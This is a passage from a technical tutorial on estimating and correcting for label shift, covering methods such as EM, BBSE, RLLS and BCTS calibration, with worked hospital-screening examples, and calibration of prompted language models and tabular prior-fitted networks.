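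A wrong prevalence affects the hospital's decisions only if it moves some patients' risk across the 10% threshold. Among 10,000 patients, 100 are sick. With the correct prevalence of 1%, the X-ray network gives nobody a risk above 10%, so the hospital acts on no one and misses all 100 cases, which is as bad as 900 false alarms. Assuming 0.5% or 2% leads to the same decisions. Assuming 5% gives patients with the finding a risk of 17%, so the hospital acts on all 2,060 of them. The result is 1,980 false alarms and 20 missed cases, which together are as bad as 2,160 false alarms. Without any correction, the hospital would act on everyone and have 9,900 false alarms.

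An error in the prevalence affects decisions in the same way as an error in the misclassification costs. Assuming a prevalence of 2% instead of 1% has almost the same effect as doubling the cost of a missed case. A hospital that knows these costs only to within a factor of two therefore gains little from estimating the prevalence very precisely.

The effect of an error in the assumed class frequency depends on the ratio between the assumed and true odds, so an error of one percentage point is serious when the true frequency is 1% but minor when it is 50%, where it changes the odds by only 4%. Godau and colleagues repeated their experiments with slightly wrong target frequencies and reached the same conclusions. However, the rarer class made up at least 9% of cases in all their two-class tasks, so these results provide little evidence about very rare diseases.

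If several deployment frequencies are plausible, the correction for a single patient should use their average, weighted by how likely each is. For example, a hospital that considers 0.5% and 2% equally likely should use 1.25%, which changes an output of 0.99 to 0.56.

With more than two classes, a prediction can withstand larger errors in the class frequencies when the most likely class has a larger lead. *Decouple then Converge* (2024) proves a bound for errors in the prior that one divides by, and the same argument works for the target prior. When the correction is applied at full strength, the predicted class cannot change if its logit exceeds the next highest by more than twice the largest error in the logarithm of any class's share.

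In the three-class example, the log probability of the third class exceeds that of the next most likely class by log(0.368/0.316), or 0.15. The predicted class therefore stays the same if every assumed share is within about 8% of its true value, in relative terms. If the true shares were 15%, 20% and 65% instead of the assumed 10%, 20% and 70%, the first class would be the most likely, with a probability of 0.42.

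## Estimating the deployment frequencies from unlabelled data

A hospital that does not know how common a disease is among its patients can often estimate the figure from their unlabelled X-rays. Under label shift, the target inputs are a mixture of distributions that the source data already describe, and only the proportions are unknown:

pₜ(x) = Σₖ pₜ(k) p(x|k)

Two families of methods estimate the deployment class frequencies from a classifier's outputs, without modelling p(x|k) for whole images. The first repeatedly corrects the classifier's probabilities and averages them. The second counts the classifier's predictions and adjusts the counts for its error rates.

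### Expectation-maximisation

Saerens and colleagues proposed the first method in the 2002 paper that derives the prior correction. It is an application of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general procedure for fitting models with unobserved quantities, which here are the labels. It starts with the source prior as its estimate of the target prior and alternates between two steps:

1. Apply the prior correction to every target input, using the current estimate of the target prior.
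2. Average the corrected probabilities over all target inputs. The averages are the new estimate.

The procedure stops when the estimate hardly changes. Take the earlier model that outputs only 0.8 or 0.2, trained where half the cases are positive and now used where 10% are. The high score goes to 26% of target cases and the low score to 74%:

| Round | Prior used in step 1 | High score becomes | Low score becomes | New estimate |
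|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.356 |
| 2 | 0.356 | 0.689 | 0.121 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.269 | 0.595 | 0.084 | 0.217 |
| Limit | 0.100 | 0.308 | 0.027 | 0.100 |

The estimate is 0.119 after ten rounds and 0.103 after twenty. It converges slowly because the scores leave the class of each case quite uncertain. With a more accurate classifier, the corrected probabilities depend less on the prior, so the estimate converges faster.

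EM climbs the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed target inputs are under a given prior. Apart from a term that does not depend on the prior, its logarithm is

L(π) = Σᵢ log Σₖ πₖ pₛ(k|xᵢ) / pₛ(k)

where π is the candidate prior and i runs over the target inputs. The inner sum is linear in π. The logarithm of a linear function is concave, meaning that it never curves upwards, and a sum of concave functions is also concave. Alexandari and colleagues use this argument to prove that EM cannot get stuck on a lower peak. Any standard convex optimiser would find the same maximum.

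In the example, the log-likelihood per case is 0.26 log(0.2 + 0.6π) + 0.74 log(0.8 − 0.6π), plus a constant. It is highest when 0.2 + 0.6π equals 0.26, the observed share of high scores, which gives π = 0.10.

### Confusion matrices: BBSE and RLLS

The same equation can be solved without iteration. In the source data, 80% of positives and 20% of negatives get the high score. If these rates still hold, the share of high scores among target cases is 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π). Setting this equal to 0.26 gives π = 0.06/0.6 = 0.10.

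Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extended this to any number of classes under the name black box shift estimation (BBSE). Let C be the confusion matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the share of held-out source examples that belong to class j and that the model assigns to class i. Let q be the vector of shares of target inputs that the model assigns to each class. The weights w(j) = pₜ(j)/pₛ(j) then satisfy

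q = Cw, so w = C⁻¹q

For the two-score model, this is a pair of equations:

0.26 = 0.4 w(positive) + 0.1 w(negative)

0.74 = 0.1 w(positive) + 0.4 w(negative)

The solution is a weight of 0.2 for the positive class and 1.8 for the negative class. Multiplying each weight by the source prior of 0.5 gives a target prior of 10% positive and 90% negative.

BBSE assumes that label shift holds, that every class in the target population also occurs in the source, and that C is invertible. The model's probabilities need not be calibrated, because BBSE measures the model's error rates instead of relying on those probabilities to be accurate. The "hard" version described here counts predicted classes, while a "soft" version averages the probabilities.

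Lipton and colleagues trace the idea to epidemiologists in 1966, who were correcting the results of imperfect screening tests. Moreo points out that it was also known in quantification, the field that estimates class frequencies in unlabelled data. Researchers there call it adjusted classify and count, and they call the EM procedure EMQ or SLD.

Inverting a matrix can magnify small errors. Lipton and colleagues bound the squared error of the estimated weights by a constant times

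(1/σ²) · [‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m]

Here n is the number of held-out source examples, m is the number of target inputs, k is the number of classes and σ is the smallest singular value of C. A small σ means that the model's predictions barely distinguish some combination of classes. The two-score model has σ = 0.3, while a perfect classifier on the same balanced data would have 0.5. Lipton and colleagues suggest choosing the available classifier with the largest σ. They also suggest building training sets with equal class frequencies if the target prior is unknown, since this limits how large the weights can be.

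Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, proposed a more stable version called RLLS. It estimates the shift θ = w − 1, which is zero for every class if nothing has changed, by minimising

‖Cθ − (q − C1)‖ + Δ‖θ‖

where 1 is a vector of ones, so that C1 is the vector of prediction shares in the source data. The first term measures how badly θ fits the target predictions. The second penalises large shifts, with a strength Δ that reflects the uncertainty in C. The final weights are 1 + λθ, with λ between 0 and 1.

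In the two-score example, the penalty has no effect when Δ is below 0.3, and the estimate is "no shift" when Δ is above 0.3. Squaring the norms would shrink every estimate a little, which Azizzadenesheli and colleagues avoided because it can shrink large shifts too much. The factor λ pulls the estimate towards the source prior. With λ = 0.5, the weights of 0.2 and 1.8 become 0.6 and 1.4, which raises the estimated share of positives from 10% to 30%.

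Both papers used the weights to retrain the classifier. Byrd and Lipton found that class weights can lose their effect in large networks, so using the estimated prior in the prior correction is usually better than retraining with weights.

### Why EM needs calibrated probabilities

Suppose the two-score network is overconfident and doubles its log-odds, so that it outputs 0.941 and 0.059 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. EM now converges to 0.228, the prior π that solves 0.941π + 0.059(1 − π) = 0.26. This would be the correct prior if 94.1% of positives and 5.9% of negatives got the high score. BBSE still gives 0.10, because the predicted classes and their error rates have not changed.

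After the prior correction, the high score becomes 0.83 instead of 0.31. Even with the right prior of 0.10 it would be 0.64.

Underconfidence can be worse. If the network halves its log-odds and outputs 0.667 and 0.333, these scores imply that at least a third of cases should get the high score, whatever the prior. Only 26% do, so the likelihood is highest when the prior probability of disease is zero. EM converges to that value, and every corrected probability of disease tends to zero.

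Garg and colleagues derived a formula for this kind of error. Their example has two normal distributions centred on +μ and −μ, equally common in the source population but with shares α and 1 − α in the target. The classifier looks only at the sign of the measurement and gives probability c to the class on that side. If the sign is right for a share p of each class, the absolute errors in EM's two weights add up to

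4 · |(1 − 2α)(p − c) / (1 − 2c)|

With p = 0.8, c = 0.941 and α = 0.1, this is 0.51. It matches the overconfident network, whose estimated weights are 0.456 and 1.544 instead of 0.2 and 1.8. The error is proportional to both the size of the shift (1 − 2α) and the miscalibration (p − c), so EM can appear to work well with a miscalibrated network until the class frequencies change a lot.

### Removing the class bias

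Temperature scaling with T = 2 would repair the overconfident network exactly, but a network that favours one class needs the class constants bₖ of BCTS:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T + bⱼ)

Fitting these constants makes the average predicted probability of each class on the held-out data equal that class's share of the data. Fitting T alone imposes only one condition, on a sum over all classes, so the average for an individual class can still differ from its share.

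Suppose the two-score network's log-odds are too high by 1, which gives outputs of 0.916 and 0.405. The best temperature on source data is 1.45, which changes these to 0.838 and 0.434. The rescaled outputs average 0.636, although only half the cases are positive. BCTS recovers 0.8 and 0.2 exactly. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) examined the same kind of error at larger scale by adding a constant to every predicted log-odds. Several estimators of class frequency became less accurate as the constant grew.

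A leftover bias causes the largest error when the user takes the source prior from the labels, because step 1 of EM divides the probabilities by that prior. With the temperature-scaled outputs of 0.838 and 0.434 and a source prior of 0.5, EM estimates that 94% of the target cases are positive, when only 10% are. Even on the source population, where the class frequencies have not changed, its estimate ends at 100%.

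The procedure in the previous section avoids this by using the average calibrated output, 0.636 here, as the source prior. Alexandari and colleagues prove that, with enough data and no shift, EM returns the prior it started from if and only if that prior is the average output. The proof needs only one round of EM. When the current estimate equals the source prior, the correction multiplies every probability by 1, so the new estimate is the average output. The estimate is therefore unchanged only if the source prior equals the average output.

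In the example, EM now finds no shift in the source population and estimates 8.6% positives in the target population. The bias still distorts the final probabilities, which are 0.22 and 0.039 instead of 0.31 and 0.027. Using the average output therefore protects against disastrous errors but is not a substitute for class constants.

An experiment by Alexandari and colleagues on photographs of the retina showed the same pattern. In the source data 73% of eyes were healthy, compared with 50% in one target population and 90% in the other. After temperature scaling, EM with the label shares as the source prior lowered accuracy by about 65 and 92 percentage points. With the average outputs as the source prior, it raised accuracy by about 2 points. After BCTS, EM raised accuracy by the same amount with either source prior, about 4 points.

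### How EM and confusion matrices compare

Alexandari and colleagues also ran the comparison that made EM with BCTS the standard method. They trained ten networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and held out 10,000 training images. They drew the target class frequencies from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of proportions that add up to one. A small Dirichlet parameter puts most images in a few classes, and a large one makes the class frequencies nearly equal. They did 100 runs for each setting.

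The table shows the median over these runs of the mean squared error in the class weights, with 8,000 held-out images and 8,000 target images:

| Method | Calibration | Dirichlet 0.1 | Dirichlet 1 | Dirichlet 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | None | 0.00795 | 0.00147 | 0.00060 |
| EM | Temperature scaling | 0.00693 | 0.00148 | 0.00058 |
| EM | BCTS | 0.00022 | 0.00043 | 0.00047 |
| BBSE, hard | None | 0.00125 | 0.00074 | 0.00055 |
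| BBSE, soft | None | 0.00092 | 0.00057 | 0.00047 |
| RLLS, soft | None | 0.00090 | 0.00057 | 0.00047 |

Under the most extreme shifts, uncalibrated EM had about nine times the squared error of soft BBSE. Calibrating with BCTS reduced EM's squared error to about a quarter of soft BBSE's, and its typical error in a weight fell from about 0.09 to 0.015. Temperature scaling alone hardly helped, presumably because it left the class bias in place. Under mild shifts, EM with BCTS was as accurate as soft BBSE.

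These results are from 2020, and even then EM was not the best method in every test. On photographs in 100 classes with mild shifts and 10,000 images, RLLS had a slightly lower error than EM when both used BCTS (0.073 against 0.088). On the retina data with half the eyes healthy and only 500 images for calibration, EM had a slightly lower error without calibration than with BCTS, although accuracy after correction was higher with BCTS.

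The experiments also suggest choosing a calibrator by its log loss on held-out source data, which was generally a better guide than ECE. This makes sense because ECE measures calibration only for the top class, while EM uses the probabilities of all classes. On the retina data, a method with a separate scale for each class but no constants had a lower ECE than BCTS when fitted on 500 images, but BCTS had a lower log loss and led to better accuracy after EM.

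Garg and colleagues then explained why the combination works. They proved that EM's estimate converges to the true weights as the number of target inputs grows, if the model has canonical calibration in the source population and its soft confusion matrix is invertible. Calibrating each class separately is not enough. Their bound on EM's error has two parts. The first shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of target inputs. The second is proportional to the model's calibration error, and more target data cannot reduce it.

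Garg and colleagues also found that EM's advantage over BBSE comes from keeping more detailed probabilities. A hard confusion matrix is itself a crude calibrator, since it replaces each output with the class frequencies among all inputs with the same predicted class. When they maximised the likelihood using these coarse probabilities, they got about the same accuracy as BBSE, so maximising a likelihood instead of solving linear equations makes little difference.

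Converting the two-score model's outputs to predicted classes loses no information, because the model has only two outputs. Information is lost in the earlier example, where a normally distributed measurement x is centred on +1 for the sick and −1 for the healthy. A confusion matrix only records whether x is above 0, so it treats a patient with x = 0.1 like one with x = 3, who is far more likely to be sick. Large-sample calculations show that, to match the precision of EM with exact posteriors, the matrix needs 1.7 times as many target inputs when 10% of patients are sick and 4.7 times as many when 1% are. With 1,000 patients at 1% prevalence, the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points for EM and 1.7 for the matrix. Garg and colleagues simulated the same pair of distributions and also found that EM's advantage grew with the shift.

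### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Zhang and colleagues report that LEIP, which counts predicted labels instead of averaging probabilities, had lower errors than EM on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits under several kinds of calibration. LEIP first counts the predicted classes of the most confident target inputs. It then goes through the remaining inputs in order of decreasing confidence, corrects each one's probabilities with the class shares counted so far, and adds the most likely class to the count. Finally, it corrects the probabilities of all inputs with the resulting shares and counts the most likely classes again.

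LEIP assumes an accurate classifier that is confident about most inputs. That assumption suits these data sets but not the two-score model. Counting that model's predicted labels gives 26% positives, and correcting with a prior of 0.26 changes none of the predictions, so LEIP's estimate stays at 26%. Starting from the true prior of 10% would not help, because the corrected model would then predict "negative" for every case and the estimate would fall to zero. EM with BCTS is the safer choice for diseases that images show only imperfectly.

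Research on quantification has moved in the direction that Garg and colleagues' analysis supports. Moreo describes methods that compare the whole distribution of a model's outputs on the target data with mixtures of its output distributions for each source class. One of them, KDEy, represents these distributions as smooth curves and has done best in recent evaluations. Moreo also proves that calibration, quantification and predicting a classifier's accuracy are equivalent, in the sense that a perfect solution to any one would solve the other two. Better estimates of class frequencies could therefore improve calibration, and vice versa.

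Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, add prior knowledge about which class frequencies are plausible by putting a Dirichlet distribution on the target prior. This slightly changes step 2 of EM, where one now adds a number of imaginary cases to each class before averaging. These cases keep the estimate away from zero, but they can have a strong effect. With 100 target cases from the two-score example, ten imaginary cases per class move the estimate from 0.10 to 0.26, while with 10,000 target cases they move it only to 0.105.

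Earlier methods fixed the number of imaginary cases or gave every class the same number. Hu and Barria estimate a separate number for each class from the data. On large image data sets with imbalanced training classes, they report up to 40% lower KL divergence from the true class frequencies than competing methods.

### Class frequencies that keep changing

Most of these methods take a batch of target inputs and assume that the prior is the same for all of them. Alsulaimawi notes that they don't address data that arrive one at a time while the prior changes. Lipton and colleagues suggested the simplest adaptation, which is to apply BBSE to a window of recent inputs. A longer window makes the estimate less noisy but slower to reflect changes in the prior.

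Suppose the share of positives in the two-score example is about 10% and rises by one percentage point every 1,000 cases. An estimate from the most recent 1,000 cases has a standard error of 2.3 points and lags behind the true share by half a point. Using 10,000 cases reduces the standard error to 0.7 points but increases the lag to 5 points. The combined error is smallest with about 2,200 cases, at roughly 2 points. Nobody knows the speed of change in advance, so this optimum is only a guide.

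Hu and Barria date research on more refined online methods to 2021, and describe later methods with guarantees on how closely the estimate can follow a changing prior. Their own online method updates a running average of the corrected probabilities after each input instead of going back over all earlier inputs, so the work per update depends only on the number of classes. The method reduced the KL divergence by up to 12%, compared with 40% for the batch version, and faster adaptation again made the estimate less precise.

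### When the inputs within a class have changed

All the methods above attribute any change in the outputs to the class frequencies, so a change in the images within a class biases the estimate. Suppose a new scanner gives 25% of healthy patients the high score instead of 20%. If 10% of patients are sick, 30.5% of all patients then get the high score, and BBSE estimates a prevalence of 17.5%. If the scanner instead lowers the healthy rate to 15%, the estimate is 2.5%. A change among the sick matters much less because there are fewer of them. If 70% of them get the high score instead of 80%, and the healthy rate stays at 20%, the estimate is 8.3%.

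*RLSbench* (2023) tested existing methods on many data sets in which p(x|y) changed along with the class frequencies, and found them brittle. Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, studies alternatives to the assumption that p(x|y) stays fixed. The choice of assumption can change the estimate a great deal. Under label shift, the 26% share of high scores implies a prevalence of 10%. If covariate shift holds instead and the two scores are exact posteriors, they are still correct in the target population, and the prevalence is their average, 35.6%.

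To detect some violations of the label shift assumption, Lipton and colleagues propose weighting each source example by the estimated weight of its class and comparing the features of the weighted examples with those of the target inputs. If label shift holds, the two should differ only by sampling error. The check requires features or scores with more than two possible values, because with two classes and only two scores, any share of high scores between 20% and 80% fits some prior perfectly.

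(Lipton and colleagues also describe a simpler test, which compares the model's predictions on source and target inputs. It detects that something has changed, but it can't tell a new prior from a new scanner.)

Some changes cannot be detected without labels. Suppose one in twelve healthy patients now has an image that looks exactly like a sick patient's, perhaps because of an old scar. The target inputs are still an exact mixture of the two source class distributions, with a weight of 17.5% on the sick class, although only 10% of patients are sick. With labels from both populations, one can compare the images within each class, and *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) provides separate tests for changes in p(y), p(x), p(x|y) and p(y|x). A random sample of labelled target cases would also give a direct estimate of the prevalence to compare with the one from EM or BBSE.

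### When a class is missing from training

A classifier has to assign every input to one of its known classes, even an input from a patient whose disease was absent from the training data. Suppose 10% of patients have the known disease, another 10% have a new one, and half of those with the new disease get the high score. The share of high scores is then 29%, so BBSE estimates that 15% of patients have the known disease and 85% are healthy. These estimates add up to one, and the third group can't be detected from them.

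The comparison with reweighted source data can help here too, because images of the new disease may be unlike any mixture of the known classes. If the new images resemble the old ones too closely, they can be detected only with labels. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) includes the new class in the model and fits the whole model with a form of EM. The likelihood is no longer guaranteed to have a single peak, so the paper recommends running EM from several starting points.

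The opposite case, a source class absent from the target population, causes little trouble. EM drives its share towards zero, and BBSE gives it a weight near zero.

### When the model confuses two classes

If a model cannot distinguish two diseases, we can estimate only their combined frequency. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) states the general condition that no class's input distribution may be a weighted combination of the others. When this condition fails, many sets of class frequencies fit the deployment data equally well.

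If two classes have identical input distributions, unlabelled data can't determine their separate frequencies. This is easy to notice with BBSE, because the confusion matrix has no inverse, or has one with very large entries. EM still returns an estimate that looks reasonable, but each round preserves the ratio between the two classes' estimated shares, so the final ratio matches the source prior whatever the true ratio is. Running EM again from a prior with a different ratio between the two classes exposes the problem, because the two estimates will disagree.

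The smallest singular value of the confusion matrix can be checked for problems before any target data arrive. If it is close to zero, Lipton and colleagues suggest merging the confusable classes, which loses their separate frequencies but keeps the other estimates accurate. They also mention a milder case, in which the model never predicts a rare class because that class never has the highest probability. The hard confusion matrix then has a row of zeros, but the soft version may still be invertible if the class gets a higher average probability when it is correct.

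### When there are few target inputs

For the two-score model with known error rates, the standard error of the estimated prevalence is 7.3 percentage points with 100 target cases, 2.3 with 1,000 and 0.7 with 10,000. With 100 cases, about 7% of samples have fewer than 20 high scores, and BBSE then gives a negative prevalence. Sipka and colleagues give an extreme example with the same error rates, in which every target input gets the high score and the equations give class shares of 4/3 and −1/3.

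A negative share is a sign that the sample is too small or that the label shift assumption doesn't hold. The common remedy is to set it to zero. Sipka and colleagues instead search for the valid prior that makes the observed counts of predicted classes most likely, which also works when the confusion matrix has no inverse. EM never gives negative shares, so the only sign of these problems is an estimate close to zero. With such an estimate, the prior correction would rule out the disease for every patient. Adding a few imaginary cases to each class can prevent this.

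Azizzadenesheli and colleagues recommend shrinking the estimated shift when there are few target inputs. In their experiments under this condition, applying the weights partially gave accuracy at least 10% higher than applying them in full or not at all. A hospital should therefore be reluctant to replace a reasonable external prevalence figure with an estimate from 100 images.

The uncertainty also affects any method that uses the weights. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, built prediction sets meant to contain the correct class 90% of the time. With 100 source and 100 target examples, sets based on estimated weights contained it much less often. To correct this, they compute an interval for each entry of the confusion matrix and each class's share of predictions, then find the smallest and largest weights consistent with all these intervals.

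This guarantee holds for any sample size, but the intervals can be wide. For the two-score model with 1,000 labelled source cases and 1,000 target cases, ordinary standard errors give a 90% interval of about 4% to 16% for the prevalence. The method of Li and colleagues gives roughly 0% to 25%.

Resampling both data sets and repeating the whole estimate each time gives an approximate interval for any of these methods. The hospital can then apply the prior correction at both ends of the interval. With a prevalence between 4% and 16%, a patient with the high score has a probability of disease between 0.14 and 0.43. If the hospital acts on any risk above 10%, it would act at either end. With a threshold of 30%, the decision would depend on the prevalence, so the hospital would need more data.

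## Pretrained and prompted models that have no known training prior

The prior correction divides by a source prior, which normally comes from labelled training or held-out data. A language model that sorts reviews into "positive" and "negative" has no such data, because it learned to predict text rather than sentiment. Its probabilities still favour one label over the other, and one can estimate this bias from unlabelled reviews.

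To use a language model as a classifier, one writes a prompt containing the task description and the input, then takes the model's probability for each label as the next word. If "positive" gets 0.06 and "negative" 0.02, dividing by their sum gives class probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. If a label spans several tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), its score is the product of their probabilities, so it also depends on the label's length. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as a separate source of bias.

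### Label bias and content-free inputs

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) showed in *Calibrate Before Use* how much these probabilities depend on the prompt. They gave the 2020 language model GPT-3 a few labelled reviews followed by one to classify. Reordering four examples could change accuracy from 54% to 93%. GPT-3 was biased towards labels that were common among the examples, labels near the end of the prompt and words that were common in its pretraining text. After three positive examples followed by a negative one, it classified nearly 90% of reviews as negative, although half were positive.

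These biases mostly shifted the probabilities in one direction. For one prompt, raising the threshold for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.68 gave an accuracy of 94%. To estimate the shift without labeled data, Zhao and colleagues replaced the review with a content-free input such as "N/A". They argued that an unbiased model should then give each label 50%, but GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%. Their method, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by its probability on the content-free input, and it raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Despite its name, it was designed to remove the bias rather than to make the probabilities match observed frequencies.

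Content-free inputs can introduce their own bias. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) describe a task in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. When both the sentence and the question are "N/A", the model favours "yes", probably because the two texts match. *Batch Calibration* instead divides the model's output by its average over a batch of real, unlabelled inputs.

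Dividing by the average class probabilities works if the classes are about equally common, but otherwise it removes the effect of the real class frequencies along with the bias. In the two-score example, when 10% of cases are positive, the exact posteriors are 0.308 and 0.027, which average 0.10 over all cases. Dividing and renormalizing turns them back into 0.8 and 0.2, which are correct only for balanced classes.

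In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) tested 12 open models and found that label bias was smaller in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions, but still large in some of them. One model with 8 billion parameters improved from 59% to 88% accuracy on a set of reading questions after a correction based on its average log probabilities over 100 questions with balanced answers. Content-free calibration also helped this model on yes/no questions, but lowered its accuracy by 10 to 14 percentage points on four-choice questions.

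Bhatt and Ivanova also tried reusing corrections. A correction from another model or prompt kept at least 80% of the benefit in only 10% of cases, and one from another dataset did so in 22%. Anyone who changes the model or the wording of the prompt should therefore estimate the bias again.

### The implicit prior

Estienne, Ferrer and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models*, connected these methods to the prior correction. They define a language model's implicit prior as its average output over unlabelled inputs from the task, which is also how the effective prior of a trained network is calculated. The prior correction can then divide the model's output by this implicit prior and multiply by the class frequencies expected in deployment. Contextual calibration is the special case in which the inputs are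 content-free and the expected frequencies are equal.

The implicit prior can also serve as the starting point for EM. Because this prior is the model's own average output, EM's estimate doesn't move if nothing has changed since development.

This only means that the starting point agrees with the model's outputs on average. Individual outputs can still be wrong. Suppose half the development reviews are positive and the correct probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, but the prompt raises all log-odds by 1, giving 0.916 and 0.405. The implicit prior is 66% positive. In deployment 10% of reviews are positive:

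| Method | Estimated share of positives | High score becomes | Low score becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | | 0.916 | 0.405 |
| EM from the true source prior (50%) | 74% | 0.968 | 0.655 |
| EM from the implicit prior (66%) | 24% | 0.637 | 0.099 |
| Exact posterior | 10% | 0.308 | 0.027 |

Starting EM from the implicit prior removes much of the error, but not all. Starting it from the true source prior gives worse probabilities than no correction, because EM then treats the label bias as a change in class frequencies.

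If the class frequencies in the development data are known, Estienne and colleagues add a constant to each class's log probability and adjust the constants until the average output matches those frequencies. They show that this gives the same constants as fitting them on individual labels with the scale fixed at 1. This works better than a single division by the implicit prior. In the example, it restores 0.8 and 0.2 exactly, while the division would give 0.85 and 0.26. After the adjustment, EM can start from 50%.

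Estienne and colleagues tested these corrections on GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, with four text datasets. With 600 unlabelled texts, both the single division and the repeated adjustment had lower error rates than content-free calibration or no correction. Using labels to also fit the scale improved the results further, especially the log loss.

### Typed decision models under simulated shift

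Typed decision models return probabilities for a list of options that the caller supplies, without generating text. One of them, Jev, appeared in September 2026 as a hosted service, and its vendor describes it as calibrated. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem tested it in October 2026 along with six other systems:

- Tev1-4B and Nimble-9B, two open typed decision models.
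- Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, the language models on which these two are based.
- DeBERTa-v3-large, a pretrained network, and a logistic regression on word frequencies, both trained on labels for each task.

The five datasets cover financial news, hate speech, types of question and, in two cases, requests to digital assistants. Each has between 3 and 150 classes. For the assistant requests, the systems chose from groups of 18 to 22 options that always included the correct one.

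To simulate label shift, Iqbal and colleagues drew 50 target priors from a Dirichlet distribution centred on the training frequencies and resampled the test examples to match each one. Resampling raises ECE even when the class frequencies stay the same, so they measured the increase in ECE against a control resampled without a shift.

They specified 35 statistical tests before the final runs. Twenty compared the two open decision models with their base models on calibration and on macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over classes. The other fifteen covered three questions about Jev on each dataset: whether its ECE grew more under shift than DeBERTa's, whether its error rate above a fixed confidence threshold grew more than DeBERTa's, and whether EM with the implicit prior reduced its ECE. Fourteen tests were significant after correction for multiple testing.

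EM reduced Jev's ECE by 2.7 percentage points on financial news (95% interval 1.6 to 3.7) and by 1.8 points on hate speech (0.8 to 2.7). It had no significant effect on the other three datasets. With five other sets of 50 target priors, the reductions on financial news and hate speech were between 1.7 and 2.5 points.

The next table compares more corrections, averaged over a separate set of 200 target priors. It gives Jev's ECE in percent. Only the last column required labelled development data for calibration:

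| Dataset | No shift | Shift, no correction | EM, implicit prior | EM, true source prior | Known target prior | BCTS, then EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant requests, 150 classes | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Assistant requests, 64 classes | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| Financial news | 9.5 | 10.7 | 8.9 | 17.2 | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| Hate speech | 27.9 | 27.1 | 25.4 | 35.2 | 18.3 | 7.1 |
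| Question types | 4.2 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 4.6 | 3.7 |

Jev's existing miscalibration mattered more than the shift. On hate speech, its ECE was about 28% before any change in class frequencies, and even correcting with the exact target prior left it at 18%. Jev was badly overconfident there, giving a confidence of at least 0.9 to 46% of the posts when only 67% of those predictions were correct. BCTS addresses overconfidence as well as label bias, which explains why it helped so much more than EM alone.

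Jev also had a strong label bias on the two datasets where EM helped. Its implicit prior for neutral financial news was 41%, while the true share was 59.5%. As in the two-score example, starting EM from the true source prior made Jev's ECE on these datasets worse than it was without correction. The same happened with the other four systems that had not been trained on the task. Iqbal and colleagues did not test first adjusting the constants to match known class frequencies.

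Content-free calibration did far more harm. On financial news and hate speech, it lowered the macro-F1 of all five systems by 8 to 27 points. Jev's ECE on financial news under shift rose from 10.7% to 47.2%. Given a content-free input, Jev puts almost all the probability on one option, so dividing by these probabilities greatly inflates the scores of the other options.

Jev was only slightly more sensitive to shift than DeBERTa. On financial news, its ECE grew 1.7 points more and its error rate on predictions above the threshold grew 2.5 points more, but there was no significant difference on the other datasets. Averaged over 2,000 target priors, the gap in ECE growth on financial news was only 0.4 points. An individual shift can still have a large effect. On hate speech, one raised Jev's error rate on predictions above the threshold by 22 points.

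Training a language model to be a decision model did not reliably improve calibration either. Nimble-9B differs from its base model only in a small set of added weights. Its ECE was 1.2 and 4.2 points lower than the base model's on the two sets of assistant requests but 9.6 points higher on financial news, where its macro-F1 was also 12 points lower. Tev1-4B was never significantly worse than its base model, but its largest gain in macro-F1, also on financial news, disappeared with more generic prompts.

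Having labels can also make a different model the better choice. On hate speech, DeBERTa's macro-F1 overtook Jev's with between 100 and 250 training labels. On the assistant requests, which have 150 classes, DeBERTa was not clearly ahead even with all 14,939 training labels.

Iqbal and colleagues describe their results for prior correction as optimistic, because resampling keeps p(x|y) fixed, while it may change in real deployments. They also say that 50 target priors were too few to measure the difference between Jev and DeBERTa reliably, and that they had used the financial test data in checks before finalizing the protocol. Jev's outputs vary between identical calls, which moved its ECE by up to 1.2 points on samples of 500 examples. The study covers only one version of one commercial model and measures calibration only for the top class.

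The restriction to options that include the correct one also matters. Jev gave the correct label a probability of exactly zero in 0.4% to 7% of test examples, which prior correction cannot repair. When a separate classifier chose the group of options and left out the correct one, the decision models and their base models still had an average confidence of 70% to 84%.

### Networks that read a table as context

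Prior-fitted networks, also called prior-data fitted networks, need no training on the user's task either, but they do see its class frequencies. TabPFN, the network pretrained on synthetic tables in the earlier comparison of resampling methods, is one of them. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) gives the quantity that the output of such a network approximates for a new row x, given a context D of labelled rows:

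p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, θ) p(θ|D) dθ

Here θ is a process that could have generated the table, and the integral weights each process by its probability given the labelled rows. The output's class prior therefore comes mainly from those rows, with some influence from the synthetic tasks. If every share of positives was equally common in pretraining, a context with 5 positives in 100 rows would imply a prior of 6/102, or 5.9%, before accounting for the new row's features.

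McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar (2026), in *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification*, tested TabPFN-2.5 on 11 two-class datasets. Its probabilities were well calibrated when the context was balanced, but too low for the minority class when that class made up only 5% to 30% of the rows.

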